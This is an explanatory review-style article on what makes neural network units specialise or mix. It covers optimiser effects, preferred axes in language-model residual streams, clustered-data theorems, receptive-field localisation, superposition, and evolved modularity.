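Gradient descent moves a unit mostly to the right, because the slope is largest in that direction. Adam's first step depends only on the sign of each slope, so it moves the horizontal and vertical weights by equal amounts, which explains the diagonals. A version of Adam with no memory of earlier slopes does this at every step. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that this simplified Adam produces the three groups, and that gradient flow produces the horizontal ones. The proofs assume unlimited data, two inputs, a simplified loss and certain distances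 between the clusters. The main result for Adam also assumes small starting weights.

They measured weight directions and the shape of the boundary, but we can also work out the units' responses in their main example. The right-hand clusters lie in the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). A unit that points right responds equally to both centres. A unit that points to the upper right has a weighted sum proportional to 0.99 for the upper centre and −0.14 for the lower one, so ReLU switches it off at the lower centre. Because the clusters are spread out, the unit remains active on about 30% of the lower one. Its responses are therefore fairly specialised for one cluster, even though its weights blend the two inputs evenly.

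In this task, Adam's preferred axes are those of the input, whereas in Singh's models they are the hidden layer's. ReLU already distinguishes the hidden units here, and Adam influences where their weight vectors point. The diagonals suited the clusters because of where the clusters happened to lie, so the result doesn't show that Adam makes units more specialised in general.

### Axes in language models

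Most modern language models are *transformers*, which process text in a series of blocks. Each block reads from a shared list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and adds its results back. Activation functions act on hidden units inside the blocks, but none acts on a single coordinate of the stream. A rotated stream could work just as well if the blocks' reading and writing weights were rotated to match. The theorems of Yamins and Nayebi cover hidden units and attention heads inside the blocks, but they give no reason to expect preferred axes in the stream.

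The residual stream seems to have preferred axes, though only weakly. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Three were Mamba models, which aren't transformers but have a comparable stream. They compared each model's coordinates with several targets, including another model's coordinates, the responses of small regions of the human brain and ratings of words.

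For each target, the researchers chose the coordinate that correlated with it most strongly on one set of texts, then measured the correlation on another set. They then rotated the axes at random, much as *Soft Matching Distance* did for image networks, to see whether the correlation fell.

| Target | Fall in correlation after rotation | Original axes better |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of another model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
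| Brain responses, two experiments | 0.011 and 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Correct endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category of a noun | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings of sensory qualities | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings of emotional qualities | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The effect is consistent but small. Between models, the average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. Even at 0.27, the best coordinate accounts for only about 7% of the variance in its partner. De Varda and colleagues also trained rotations to maximise the correlations, and these produced higher correlations than the original axes for every model and target. Most of the information about these features therefore lies along directions other than the coordinates.

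The researchers also tested how many coordinates are needed to read out a feature. They fitted linear readouts for the word and sentence features and measured how unevenly the weights were distributed. In every model, the readouts relied more heavily on a few coordinates with the original axes than after random rotations. This doesn't show that the coordinates are monosemantic, because a coordinate can carry more information about a feature than a random direction does and still respond to many other features.

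Training creates most of the advantage of the original axes. De Varda and colleagues followed pairs of Pythia models in five sizes, with the two models in each pair trained from different random starts. Before training, the advantage averaged 0.003, too little to distinguish from zero. After 143,000 steps it averaged 0.014, and the largest increase came after about step 30,000.

The cause is uncertain. De Varda and colleagues propose two explanations but test neither. One is Adam, which rescales the update of each weight that writes to the stream. The other is the hidden units inside the blocks, which do have preferred axes because of their activation functions. If a few of these units supply most of the input to one coordinate, that coordinate may respond to the same features as they do. The two could work together, because Adam also adjusts the weights that connect hidden units to the stream.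 Singh's experiments with transformers show that Adam can break a rotation symmetry, but not that it aligns the stream's coordinates with features.

Earlier work on image networks found that the original axes were much closer to the best possible rotation than they are in language networks. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require more mixing, because the same list of numbers has to represent grammar, meaning and much else. But the comparison also involves different parts of different architectures, so the difference between images and language may not be the reason.

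### Learning without units

How much of a network's learning depends on having separate units at all? Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, approach this by removing the units from the model. (An ODE is an ordinary differential equation, and an MLP is a network of the kind described throughout, here with one hidden layer.)

Their model first transforms the input linearly, h = Ax, then forms every product of the entries of h (single entries, pairs, triples and so on) and adds them up with adjustable readout weights. No function acts on one entry at a time, so the readout can compensate for any rotation of h. The nonlinear step therefore has no preferred axes and no separate units to specialise.

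For simple targets, a few equations describe how the model learns. If the correct answer is a single input z₁, scaled to have variance 1, the loss is

L = ½(1 − c·a·b)²,

where a is the strength with which the hidden layer carries z₁, b is the readout weight, and c is a constant that depends on the activation function and the input's original variance. Gradient flow then gives

da/dt = (1 − cab) · cb and db/dt = (1 − cab) · ca.

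The product ab grows slowly while both factors are small, then quickly, and stops growing when cab reaches 1. The loss therefore plateaus and then drops sharply, as in ordinary networks.

When Turnbull and colleagues compared these predictions with real networks, the loss curves matched closely for linear targets and for single quadratic terms. The equations also correctly predicted that, all else being equal, z₁z₂ takes √2 times as many steps to learn as z₁². For *staircase* targets such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, where each term builds on the one before, the loss fell in three steps at roughly the predicted times. Turnbull and colleagues find this agreement surprising, because no rigorous chain of approximations leads from the network to the equations.

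The units in the network that learned z₁ + z₁z₂ specialised somewhat, but the prediction remained accurate, so the loss curve was almost the same as it would have been without specialised units. A close match between a theory and a loss curve is therefore weak evidence about what single units do.

The match was poorer for a target with two quadratic terms, (z₁² − 1) + (z₂² − 1). About 500 of the network's 8,000 units developed weighted sums with a variance orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and the loss fell earlier than predicted. Turnbull and colleagues think this group caused the early fall, though they did not test this by removing the group. Their measure identifies the units with large variance but does not show which features those units represent. Rotating z₁ and z₂ leaves this target unchanged, so the units could respond to combinations of the two.

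Preferred axes allow single units to specialise but do not guarantee that they will. Tanh drew activity towards its axes in Bird's autoencoders, but it did not give the two tasks separate units in the networks of Saha and colleagues.

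## Which data produce specialised units, and which leave them mixed?

The activation function and the optimiser can encourage features to align with single units, but the data determine which features there are to represent. If different inputs need different treatment, a unit may specialise in one group of them. If there are more features to represent than units, some units have to represent more than one.

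### Clustered inputs

In the clustered data of Abedsoltan and colleagues, each input x belongs to one of K clusters. Cluster c has a centre μ_c, a *predictive direction* v_c and a function g_c, and the correct answer for its inputs is

y = g_c(v_c·x) + a little noise.

During training the network receives x and y, but nothing tells it which cluster x came from.

In the main experiment there are 25 clusters, and each input has 60 entries. The first 25 entries identify the cluster. For an input from cluster 3, entry 3 is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0. The next 25 entries are random numbers, and only one matters for each input. In cluster 3 it is entry 28, which is noise for every other cluster. The last ten entries never matter. Each cluster's function is a quadratic, a cubic, a sine or a tanh.

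In these experiments, the *specialisation score* (how closely a unit's weight vector w lines up with one cluster's plane) is

S = the largest value, over all clusters, of √((w·μ_c)² + (w·v_c)²) / |w|,

and a unit counts as specialised if S is at least 0.9. The *monosemanticity score* is

M = (mean squared response to the unit's own cluster) / (sum of the mean squared responses to each cluster).

The networks had 4,096 hidden units and one of four activation functions. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. ReGLU and SwiGLU are *gated*: each unit computes two weighted sums, applies ReLU or a smooth version of it to one, and multiplies the result by the other. A gated unit counts as specialised only if both its weight vectors align with the same cluster. Abedsoltan and colleagues scored only the *active* units, the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total importance. An ungated unit's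 importance is the length of its incoming weight vector times the size of its readout.

| | ReLU | GELU | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active units | 3,879 | 431 | 406 | 249 |
| Specialised share of active units | 15.7% | 77.7% | 44.3% | 57.7% |
| Number of specialised units (approximate) | 609 | 335 | 180 | 144 |
| Specialised units with M above 0.5 | 65.7% | 45.7% | 95.6% | 71.8% |

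To test how often such alignment arises by chance, the researchers randomly rotated each unit's weights, keeping the amount of weight on the cluster-identifying entries and the amount on the predictive entries fixed. They repeated this 5,000 times for each trained network, and no rotated unit reached a score of 0.9.

The shares are easy to misread because the networks differ so much in their number of active units. The ReLU network has the lowest share of specialised units but the largest number of them. A higher share also doesn't go with better predictions, since the SwiGLU network had the smallest error on new inputs but a lower share of specialised units than the GELU network.

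A unit can be perfectly aligned and still respond to every cluster. For example, a ReLU unit with a weight of 1 on entry 3, a weight of 1 on entry 28 and no bias has a specialisation score of 1. But entry 28 varies just as much in the other 24 clusters, and the unit is active on about half of their inputs, so M is only about 0.14. Raising the weight on entry 3 to 3 and adding a bias of −3 increases M to about 0.98 and leaves the specialisation score at 1. In cluster 3, the bias cancels the contribution from entry 3, while in the other clusters it keeps the unit off for almost all inputs.

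In this first experiment, the centres and predictive directions lay along single input entries, and Abedsoltan and colleagues trained with Adam, which can favour such directions. They repeated the test with 50 clusters and random predictive directions, using 20 entries to identify the cluster and 20 for prediction. With 50 predictive directions in 20 dimensions, many had to overlap. In a further test, each cluster had three predictive directions instead of one.

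| Specialised share of active units | ReLU | GELU | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random direction per cluster | 22.2% | 74.6% | 75.3% | 39.9% |
| Three random directions per cluster | 24.3% | 70.6% | 95.2% | 63.1% |

Chance alignment was again practically zero, so the specialisation doesn't depend on the features coinciding with input entries. In both tests, more than 99% of the specialised ReLU units also had M above 0.5.

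The pattern of activity across units also identifies which cluster an input belongs to. In a separate experiment, the researchers sorted inputs into K groups using only how much each active ReLU unit contributed to the output. They then fitted a separate predictor to each group, and these predictors came close to ones fitted with the true clusters. The researchers did not run the causal test of switching off the units for one cluster and checking that only predictions for that cluster get worse.

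### Why a blend of clusters is unstable

The first theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues explains how ReLU units could come to specialise on such data. It assumes that every cluster uses the same cubic function, (t³ − 3t)/√6, and that all the centres and predictive directions are perpendicular to one another. The clusters may overlap. Readouts start at zero, incoming weights start small and random, and training is gradient flow with unlimited data.

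As in other models with small starting weights, each unit at first turns almost independently to strengthen its own correlation with the correct answers. If its weight vector has length 1, and its overlaps with μ_c and v_c are b_c and ρ_c, this correlation is

Σ_c b_c · G(b_c) · ρ_c³,

apart from a sign and a constant. G(b) is the height of the standard bell curve at b. The unit's readout takes the sign of the correlation almost immediately, and from then on the unit turns to make the correlation larger in size.

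The factor b_c means that a unit gains nothing from a predictive direction unless it also has some weight on that cluster's centre. This is because ReLU has no cubic part when its inputs are centred on zero, as in the comparison with the model of Şimşek and colleagues. Weight on the centre shifts the unit's sums for that cluster, and the shifted function has a cubic part. The best split of the squared weight is about 21% on the centre and 79% on the predictive direction.

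The factor ρ_c³ favours units that concentrate on one cluster, much as cubic correlations lead units to one frequency in modular addition. In the formula above, a unit devoted to one cluster reaches a correlation of about 0.116, compared with about 0.061 for a unit balanced between two clusters.

The balanced unit is also unstable. To isolate the effect of the cube, suppose a unit has squared overlaps of 0.5 with each of two predictive directions. The cubes of the overlaps add up to 0.707. If one squared overlap rises to 0.6 and the other falls to 0.4, the sum rises to 0.718. It rises whichever cluster gains, so any small imbalance grows. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that every balanced blend is a saddle of this kind and that only single-cluster directions are stable. From almost every random start, each unit therefore comes arbitrarily close to a single cluster's plane, provided the starting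 weights are small enough.

Which cluster a unit chooses depends only on its random starting direction. By symmetry all clusters are equally likely, and the units choose independently. With m units, the chance of missing a particular cluster is (1 − 1/K)^m, which is at most exp(−m/K), so the chance of missing at least one of the K clusters is at most K · exp(−m/K). To keep this below η, it is enough to have

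m ≥ K log(K/η).

For 25 clusters and η = 0.01, this gives 25 × log(2,500) ≈ 195.6, or 196 units. With only 25 units, random choice would leave about nine clusters without a unit on average. A network can cover all its clusters without competition between units, but doing so reliably requires almost eight times as many units as clusters.

The theorem guarantees alignment at some finite time early in training, before the network has fitted anything. It doesn't cover the rest of training, when the units do affect one another, and it doesn't cover monosemanticity.

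The cubic function matters too. In the theorem every unit specialises, but most active ReLU units in the experiments did not. One possible reason is that the experiments also used quadratic functions, which don't push a unit towards one feature over a blend, and sines and tanhs, whose linear parts favour averages. Abedsoltan and colleagues also mention a contrasting 2025 result by Kawata and colleagues. Under its assumptions, a mixture of experts trained by stochastic gradient descent finds the clusters, but an ordinary network doesn't with a comparable amount of computation and data.

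### How specialised units save data

The second theorem concerns the benefit of specialised units. It assumes that the cluster-identifying entries contain no noise, so that μ_c·x is exactly 1 for inputs from cluster c and 0 for all others. One can then build a pair of ReLU units that affects the output in one cluster only:

φ(v_c·x − t · μ_c·x) − φ(v_c·x − (t + 1) · μ_c·x).

For an input from any other cluster, both terms equal φ(v_c·x) and cancel. For an input from cluster c, the pair's output is 0 while v_c·x is below t, rises to 1 as v_c·x goes from t to t + 1, and then stays at 1. A network can add up many such ramps to approximate a bounded function g as closely as necessary, separately in each cluster.

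Such a network needs only moderately large weights, and networks with limited weights can't overfit too badly. Abedsoltan and colleagues use this to prove that, among networks whose weights stay within a suitable limit, the one that best fits the training data has an error that tends to zero as the number of clusters, K, grows. The proof requires the number of training examples to grow in proportion to K⁷. Doubling the number of clusters therefore takes 128 times as much data, though the requirement grows only polynomially.

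They compare this with the *Recursive Feature Machine*, a method without hidden units that learns how important each input direction is and applies the same weighting to every input. If all K predictive directions matter equally often, the ideal weighting gives them equal weight and can't represent that v₃ matters only in cluster 3. Even with the ideal weighting, the method's error doesn't tend to zero when the number of examples grows as any fixed power of K.

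In experiments, the Recursive Feature Machine did about as well as the neural networks when the data had one or two clusters, but the networks did clearly better when there were 10 or 50.

The theorem is about the best-fitting network under a limit on weights, which gradient descent may not find. The theorem also does not prove that this network has specialised units. The proof uses a specialised network to show that a good fit exists, but a different network might fit even better. Both units in each pair can also be active on every cluster, because their outputs cancel elsewhere only when combined, so the units are specialised by weights but far from monosemantic.

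### Sharp edges and local receptive fields

Images have no obvious clusters, yet many units in image networks respond only to a small patch of the image. The part of the input that influences a unit is its *receptive field*. Engineers usually make receptive fields local by connecting each unit to a few neighbouring pixels. What would make a unit's receptive field local if the unit starts with connections to every pixel?

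Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained fully connected networks on artificial images of 28 × 28 pixels. To make an image, they generated a smooth random pattern z and passed every pixel through an S-shaped function:

pixel value = ψ(g · z) / Z.

The constant Z keeps the variance at 1, and the gain g controls how sharp the images are. With a small gain, pixel values follow a bell curve and the image looks blurred. A large gain pushes most values towards two extremes, which creates sharp edges between light and dark regions. The network had to distinguish images with small regions from those with larger ones.

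A network with 100 hidden units classified more than 98% of the images correctly. About half of its units developed local receptive fields, which together covered the whole image. The others carried wave-like patterns that extended across it. Ingrosso and Goldt measured localisation by

IPR = Σᵢ wᵢ⁴ / (Σᵢ wᵢ²)²,

which is 1 if all the weight lies on one pixel and 1/784, or about 0.001, if it is spread evenly.

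When the same network was trained on images drawn from a Gaussian distribution with exactly the same correlations between every pair of pixels as the originals, its accuracy was only slightly lower, but no unit became local. These correlations alone therefore can't explain why units became local on the original images.

To find out what makes a unit become local, Ingrosso and Goldt analysed a single unit with a simplified activation function. The equation for how its weights change has two terms. The first depends only on correlations between pairs of pixels, and by itself it turns the weights into a combination of a few waves. The second depends on the *fourth-order cumulant*, which measures how far the average product of four pixel values differs from what the pairwise correlations would imply. For bell-curve images this difference is zero. When they left the cumulant out of the equation,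 the unit didn't become local at any level of sharpness.

The cumulant part is cubic in the weights, so it strengthens large weights disproportionately. It also takes effect late. Early in training, the network's error matched the predictions of a theory that treats the images as Gaussian data, and it stopped matching them at about the time the receptive fields became local.

But not every departure from a bell curve produces local units. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, identified the property that matters as the *excess kurtosis* of the pixel values,

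⟨x⁴⟩ / ⟨x²⟩² − 3.

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve, positive if extreme values are rare but very large, and negative if most values lie near two limits. Pixels that are +1 or −1 equally often have the lowest possible value, −2.

Lufkin and colleagues derived an equation for one ReLU unit early in training. The push on the weight of pixel i depends on a, the correlation between that pixel and the unit's weighted sum, through a function they call the amplifier. We can calculate its values for two kinds of pixel:

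| Correlation a | Push, bell-curve pixels | Push, pixels of +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.436 |
| 0.8 | 0.638 | 0.818 |

For bell-curve pixels, the push is proportional to the correlation. For two-valued pixels, it grows faster than the correlation, so a region with a slight lead pulls further ahead. Because neighbouring pixels are correlated, the lead extends to a patch rather than a single pixel. For pixels with positive excess kurtosis, the push grows more slowly than the correlation, and the weights spread out.

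Simulations of a single unit agreed with this. Across 30 random starts per setting, the unit became local when the excess kurtosis was sufficiently negative and stayed spread out when it was positive. The random start determined where the patch formed, and for two-valued pixels the equation predicted its position in 26 of 28 runs. Networks of ten units with fixed readouts behaved the same way. When the readouts could also change, some units remained spread out even with negative excess kurtosis.

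The result also depends on distant pixels being nearly independent. Lufkin and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, a single unit learns a wave if the data are *elliptical*, meaning that points of equal probability form ellipses. This holds even for elliptical data very far from a bell curve.

The control experiments show that changing only the higher-order statistics of the inputs can determine whether units specialise. We can't conclude that image networks develop local edge detectors this way, because neither study trained on photographs. Lufkin and colleagues also point out that their units, unlike edge detectors, don't develop a preferred orientation, and Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks trained to classify real images don't become local without special techniques.

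### More features than units

A layer with fewer units than there are useful features can't give each feature its own unit. It can ignore some features or store several in the same unit. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated it in small networks in 2022.

The model compresses n features into m hidden values and then tries to recover them:

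h = Wx, and output = φ(Wᵀh + b), with φ = ReLU and m smaller than n.

To see when sharing helps, take two features, x₁ and x₂, and a single hidden value. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the network stores only x₁, it recovers x₁ perfectly, and its best estimate of x₂ is the constant p, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p).

Alternatively, the network can store h = x₁ − x₂ and output φ(h) for the first feature and φ(−h) for the second. If only x₁ is 1, then h = 1 and the outputs are (1, 0). If only x₂ is 1, then h = −1 and the outputs are (0, 1). The network fails only when both features are 1, because they cancel in h and both outputs are 0. This happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 2, so the average error is 2p².

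| Probability p of each feature | Error if one feature has the unit | Error if both share it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

Sharing is better when p is below one third. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere with each other.

The ReLU at the output is essential. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of reading two features back from one hidden value. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers almost all of their variance, but a linear readout always leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

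With five features and two hidden values, the arrangement changes in steps as the features become rarer. When the features are usually present, the network stores the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four of them as two opposed pairs, like x₁ and x₂ above. When each is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

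Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If all the directions have length 1 and one feature has the value 1, its two neighbours each receive a false signal of about 0.31, and the other two features each receive about −0.81. ReLU removes the negative signals. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the positive false signals, but it would reduce the true signal to 0.69.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes three cases for equally important features. If the network represents no more features than it has hidden values, the features need not overlap. If it represents more than that but still leaves some out, superposition is partial. If it represents all of them, superposition is full. Which case has the lowest loss depends on the data and the width of the hidden layer.

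Rare features could explain why mixed units are so common in language models. Text contains a vast number of specific topics, names and phrases, most of which are absent from any one sentence. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that units with a single clear meaning seem rare in large language models, whereas many units in the early layers of one image network correspond to single features. But the paper warns that it is very unclear how far its results apply to real networks. In the toy model, we know the features in advance, and the only task is to recover them.

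### Mixing without a shortage of units

A layer can have mixed units even when it isn't short of space. Shi and colleagues point out in their survey that features with perpendicular directions don't interfere, but still produce mixed units if those directions are rotated relative to the units, much as in the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues. Mixing can also save energy when certain extreme values never occur together, as in the range condition of Dorrell and colleagues.

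Units may also become mixed by accident. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises a 2023 argument for this by Lecomte and colleagues, who used both theory and experiments. They argued that random starting weights, penalties and noise in the units can align several features with the same unit early in training. Gradient descent then strengthens the overlap, even if the layer has enough units to keep the features apart. The shared unit can be stable even though the network's performance doesn't require it.

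A simple count shows how common such accidents could be. Suppose each of n features independently ends up on one of m units at random. The expected number of pairs of features that share a unit is

n(n − 1) / (2m).

For 100 features, the expected number of pairs sharing a unit is about 50 with 100 units, 5 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. A layer ten times as wide as necessary would still have a few shared units. (The same randomness leaves some clusters without a unit in the coverage bound above.) In a real network, features aren't assigned to units independently, and the count doesn't show whether training would undo the overlap.

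It is hard to tell accidental mixing from superposition by looking at a trained network. Retraining from a different random start doesn't settle the question, because the start can influence which features share a unit in both cases. Changing the layer's width is more informative. Mixing caused by superposition, which comes from a shortage of units, should disappear once there is room for every feature, whereas accidental mixing should decline gradually as the layer gets wider.

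In the clustered-data experiments of Abedsoltan and colleagues, the ReLU network had 4,096 units for 25 clusters, yet about two-thirds of its active units had a specialisation score below 0.7. The GELU network made smaller errors with 431 active units, so a shortage of units probably wasn't the reason. This is only indirect evidence that accident was the cause. A low score can also come from weight on entries that never matter, and the researchers didn't test whether the less specialised units would separate under other starting weights or penalties.

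Mixing is hard to measure in language models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) shows that inputs which seem to involve different concepts may share a word. A unit that responds to "bank" in sentences about rivers and about money appears to mix two unrelated concepts, but it may only detect the word. Some of the apparent superposition in these models could therefore come from the choice of test sentences. It is still unclear how much of the rest comes from a shortage of units and how much from accidents of training.

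## What would show that specialisation follows from the stated rules of training?

The explanations so far all claim that units specialise given a network's architecture, data, loss, starting weights and update rule, although none of these rules specifies specialised units. Taken literally, this is trivially true. Training is a computation, so the full set of rules, including the random numbers behind the starting weights and the order of the examples, determines the final weights, whether the units end up specialised or mixed. A useful explanation has to identify which rules matter and how often they lead to specialisation when the random numbers change.

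Philosophers use *emergence* for large-scale outcomes of small-scale processes. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a property of a whole system *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the external conditions and the rule that governs the parts, "but only by simulation".

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three of them are. A five-cell pattern called the glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, although nothing in the rule refers to movement. Bedau knew of only one way to find out whether another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows for ever, which was to run the game.

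In a neural network, the weights correspond to the cells, the update rule to the rule of the game, and the data and starting weights to the external conditions. The definition usefully requires that specialisation be derivable from the update rule and these conditions. The words "only by simulation" are less helpful, because they exclude the cases that researchers understand best. For example, there is a proof that two ReLU units come to match their teacher units, and it explains this better than any number of simulations would.

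Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that the definition must also require the large-scale property to be *compressible*, meaning that it has a short description. Specialisation often meets this condition. The modular-addition network of He and colleagues has 512 units with 46 weights each, for a total of 23,552 weights. Once each unit follows a single frequency and its output phase is twice its input phase, the network can be described almost completely by 2,048 numbers, four per unit (a frequency, a phase and two sizes).

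Bedau also warns that a simulation is full of accidental detail and can hide a simpler explanation. Similarly, a training run that ends with specialised units proves that the rules can produce them, but doesn't show which rules were responsible.

### Tests for an explanation

An explanation should list every training rule that could matter. He and colleagues trained their network with AdamW, a version of Adam that can apply weight decay. Someone who listed only the gradient could attribute to it an effect that came from weight decay or from the separate step sizes that Adam gives to each weight.

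The rules must also not already contain specialisation in another form. A router assigns inputs to parts of the network, a penalty on mixing directly rewards specialised units, and a teacher made of separate units provides roles for the student's units to copy. We can test for this by checking whether a network of the same design could reach the same loss with mixed units. This is possible in modular addition but not in the two-ReLU model. The rules can include clusters in the data, since these describe inputs and answers without assigning a role to any unit.

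One run may be a fluke, so the result needs either a proof or runs from many random starts. If specialisation occurred in only 37% of runs, it would still appear in all three of three runs about one time in 20. By the same standard, 50 successes in 50 runs would rule out rates below about 94%. Abedsoltan and colleagues ran each of their main experiments three times. The share of specialised ReLU units had a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points, and each run contained thousands of units, so three runs are more informative here than they would be for an all-or-nothing outcome. But the training data were the same each time, so these runs don't show how much the share depends on the sample.

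A stronger test is to predict each unit's role before training, because it is easy to find a plausible reason for almost any arrangement afterwards. In modular addition with 11 frequencies, a random guess about a unit's final frequency is right only 9% of the time, so a theory that uses the starting weights can be tested by whether its predictions are right more often than that.

Removing a supposed cause of specialisation should remove the specialisation. But if two causes are each sufficient, removing either one alone changes nothing, so researchers should also remove both together. Removing a cause may also remove too much else. For example, the model of Turnbull and colleagues drops everything that distinguishes one unit from another, so it can't show which property of an activation function matters for specialisation.

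Controls are necessary because untrained units can look specialised by chance. Suppose a network has four inputs and two clusters, each with its own plane, and the planes are perpendicular. A unit whose weights point in a random direction has a 38% chance of scoring at least 0.9 on the specialisation score of Abedsoltan and colleagues. The chance is 11% with six inputs and three clusters, and practically zero with 60 inputs and 25 clusters. A comparison with random rotations instead tests whether the units differ from other directions in the layer. If rotated directions score as high, the units aren't special, though the layer may still contain clear features.

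The result should also hold beyond toy networks. A theorem about one hidden layer can be true and still not apply to a deep network trained on text, which has far more features than a toy model. Those features may overlap or depend on one another in ways that the theorem excludes.

### Is gradient descent needed?

If a different way of searching for weights also produces specialised units, the explanation can't depend entirely on gradient descent. Simulated evolution, for example, copies the networks that perform best, changes the copies at random and repeats this for many generations, without calculating gradients.

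Most of this research measures *modules*, groups of units with many connections inside the group and few to the rest of the network. A module can consist entirely of mixed units, and a specialised unit need not belong to a module. Learned features differ from both, because a network can represent a feature along a direction that involves every unit in a layer.

According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, simulated evolution usually produces networks without modules because these are far more numerous and often perform better. Even a population that starts with modular networks soon loses its modules, since many of the possible new connections between modules improve performance.

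Kashtan and Alon found in 2005 that networks became modular when they evolved under alternating goals that combined the same subproblems in different ways, but not when they evolved under one fixed goal. In one of their problems, a network received eight pixels and had to recognise certain patterns in the left and right halves of the image. It might have to report whether both halves contained such a pattern under one goal, and whether at least one did under another. However, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* points out that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other kinds of network.

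*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) used the same eight-pixel problem but kept the goal fixed. In 50 runs, evolution selected networks only for correct answers on all 256 possible images. In another 50, it also favoured networks with shorter connections, measured by the sum of their squared lengths. Connection length affected selection only a quarter of the time, so performance still mattered more. Each run lasted 25,000 generations.

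Modularity was measured by Q, the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share expected if the connections were random. If a network divides into two equal modules and 90% of its connections lie inside them, compared with the 50% expected at random, Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
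| Runs with one unit that solves the left half and another that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Correct answers, median run | 98% | 100% |
| Generations needed to adapt from "both halves" to "at least one half" | 65 | 3 |

The row on units that solve one half is the closest measure of specialised units. Of the runs with a cost, 56% separated the inputs but only 39% had a pair of units that each solved one half, so at least 17% had separate modules without such a pair. A network can therefore divide clearly into modules without having single units that solve the subproblems.

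Clune and colleagues ruled out several other causes. Replacing the connection cost with a random second objective didn't increase modularity. A cost based on the number of connections worked as well as the original, which was based on their length. Placing the inputs at random positions still gave a modularity score (Q) of 0.35. The task didn't require modules, since perfect solutions existed at every level of modularity.

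Other results suggest that part of the modularity is unrelated to the task. Among randomly generated networks, those with lower connection costs tended to be more modular, whatever their performance. A connection cost also increased modularity on a problem that doesn't divide into parts. A high Q alone is therefore weak evidence that different parts of a network do different work. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* examines function more directly by marking the units that solve a subproblem. On three logic problems with nested parts, a connection cost again produced networks with clearer functional organisation.

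These experiments show that penalising connections can encourage specialised units without gradient descent. Nobody trained the same networks on the eight-pixel problem by gradient descent for comparison, so the experiments don't show that gradient descent is better at producing such units without the penalty.

### Learning the features of modular addition without training weights

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found that a method with no hidden units can learn modular arithmetic. They used the Recursive Feature Machine, which the clustered-data study compared with neural networks. The method is built on a *kernel machine*, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. It repeats three steps:

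1. Solve directly for the kernel machine that fits the training examples exactly.
2. Measure how strongly the prediction changes with each input entry and each pair of entries, averaged over the training examples.
3. Use these measurements to reweight the inputs, then fit again.

The measurements in step 2 form a matrix G, the average of g·gᵀ, where g lists the slopes of the prediction with respect to the inputs. When there are several outputs, G is the sum of their matrices. The method therefore uses slopes, but never to adjust weights by gradient descent.

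With p = 61, the training error was zero from the start, but accuracy on unseen pairs stayed close to zero for about the first eight rounds, then rose quickly to 100%. Meanwhile, the part of the matrix that relates the two numbers had been developing a striped, *circulant* pattern, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. A circulant matrix treats the numbers as points on a circle, and multiplying a wave by it can change the wave's size and phase but not its frequency. When Mallinar and colleagues used a *random* circulant matrix to transform the inputs to an ordinary kernel machine, the machine learned the task without any feature learning of its own.

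The same pattern appeared in networks of z² units trained on half of all pairs. For the four arithmetic operations, WᵀW, where the rows of W are the units' incoming weights, had correlations between 0.92 and 0.96 with the square root of the network's own G.

This comparison can't reveal whether single units are specialised, because rotating the units leaves the matrix unchanged:

(QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW.

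A layer whose units each have one frequency can have the same matrix as a layer whose units mix all the frequencies. The result does show that waves suit modular arithmetic well enough for a very different method to find them, but it doesn't explain why each unit of a neural network ends up with only one frequency.

### Two searches, one architecture

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest comparison of search methods on one architecture. It studies small networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Since the picture covers every possible input, another picture can show how a hidden unit responds to all of them.

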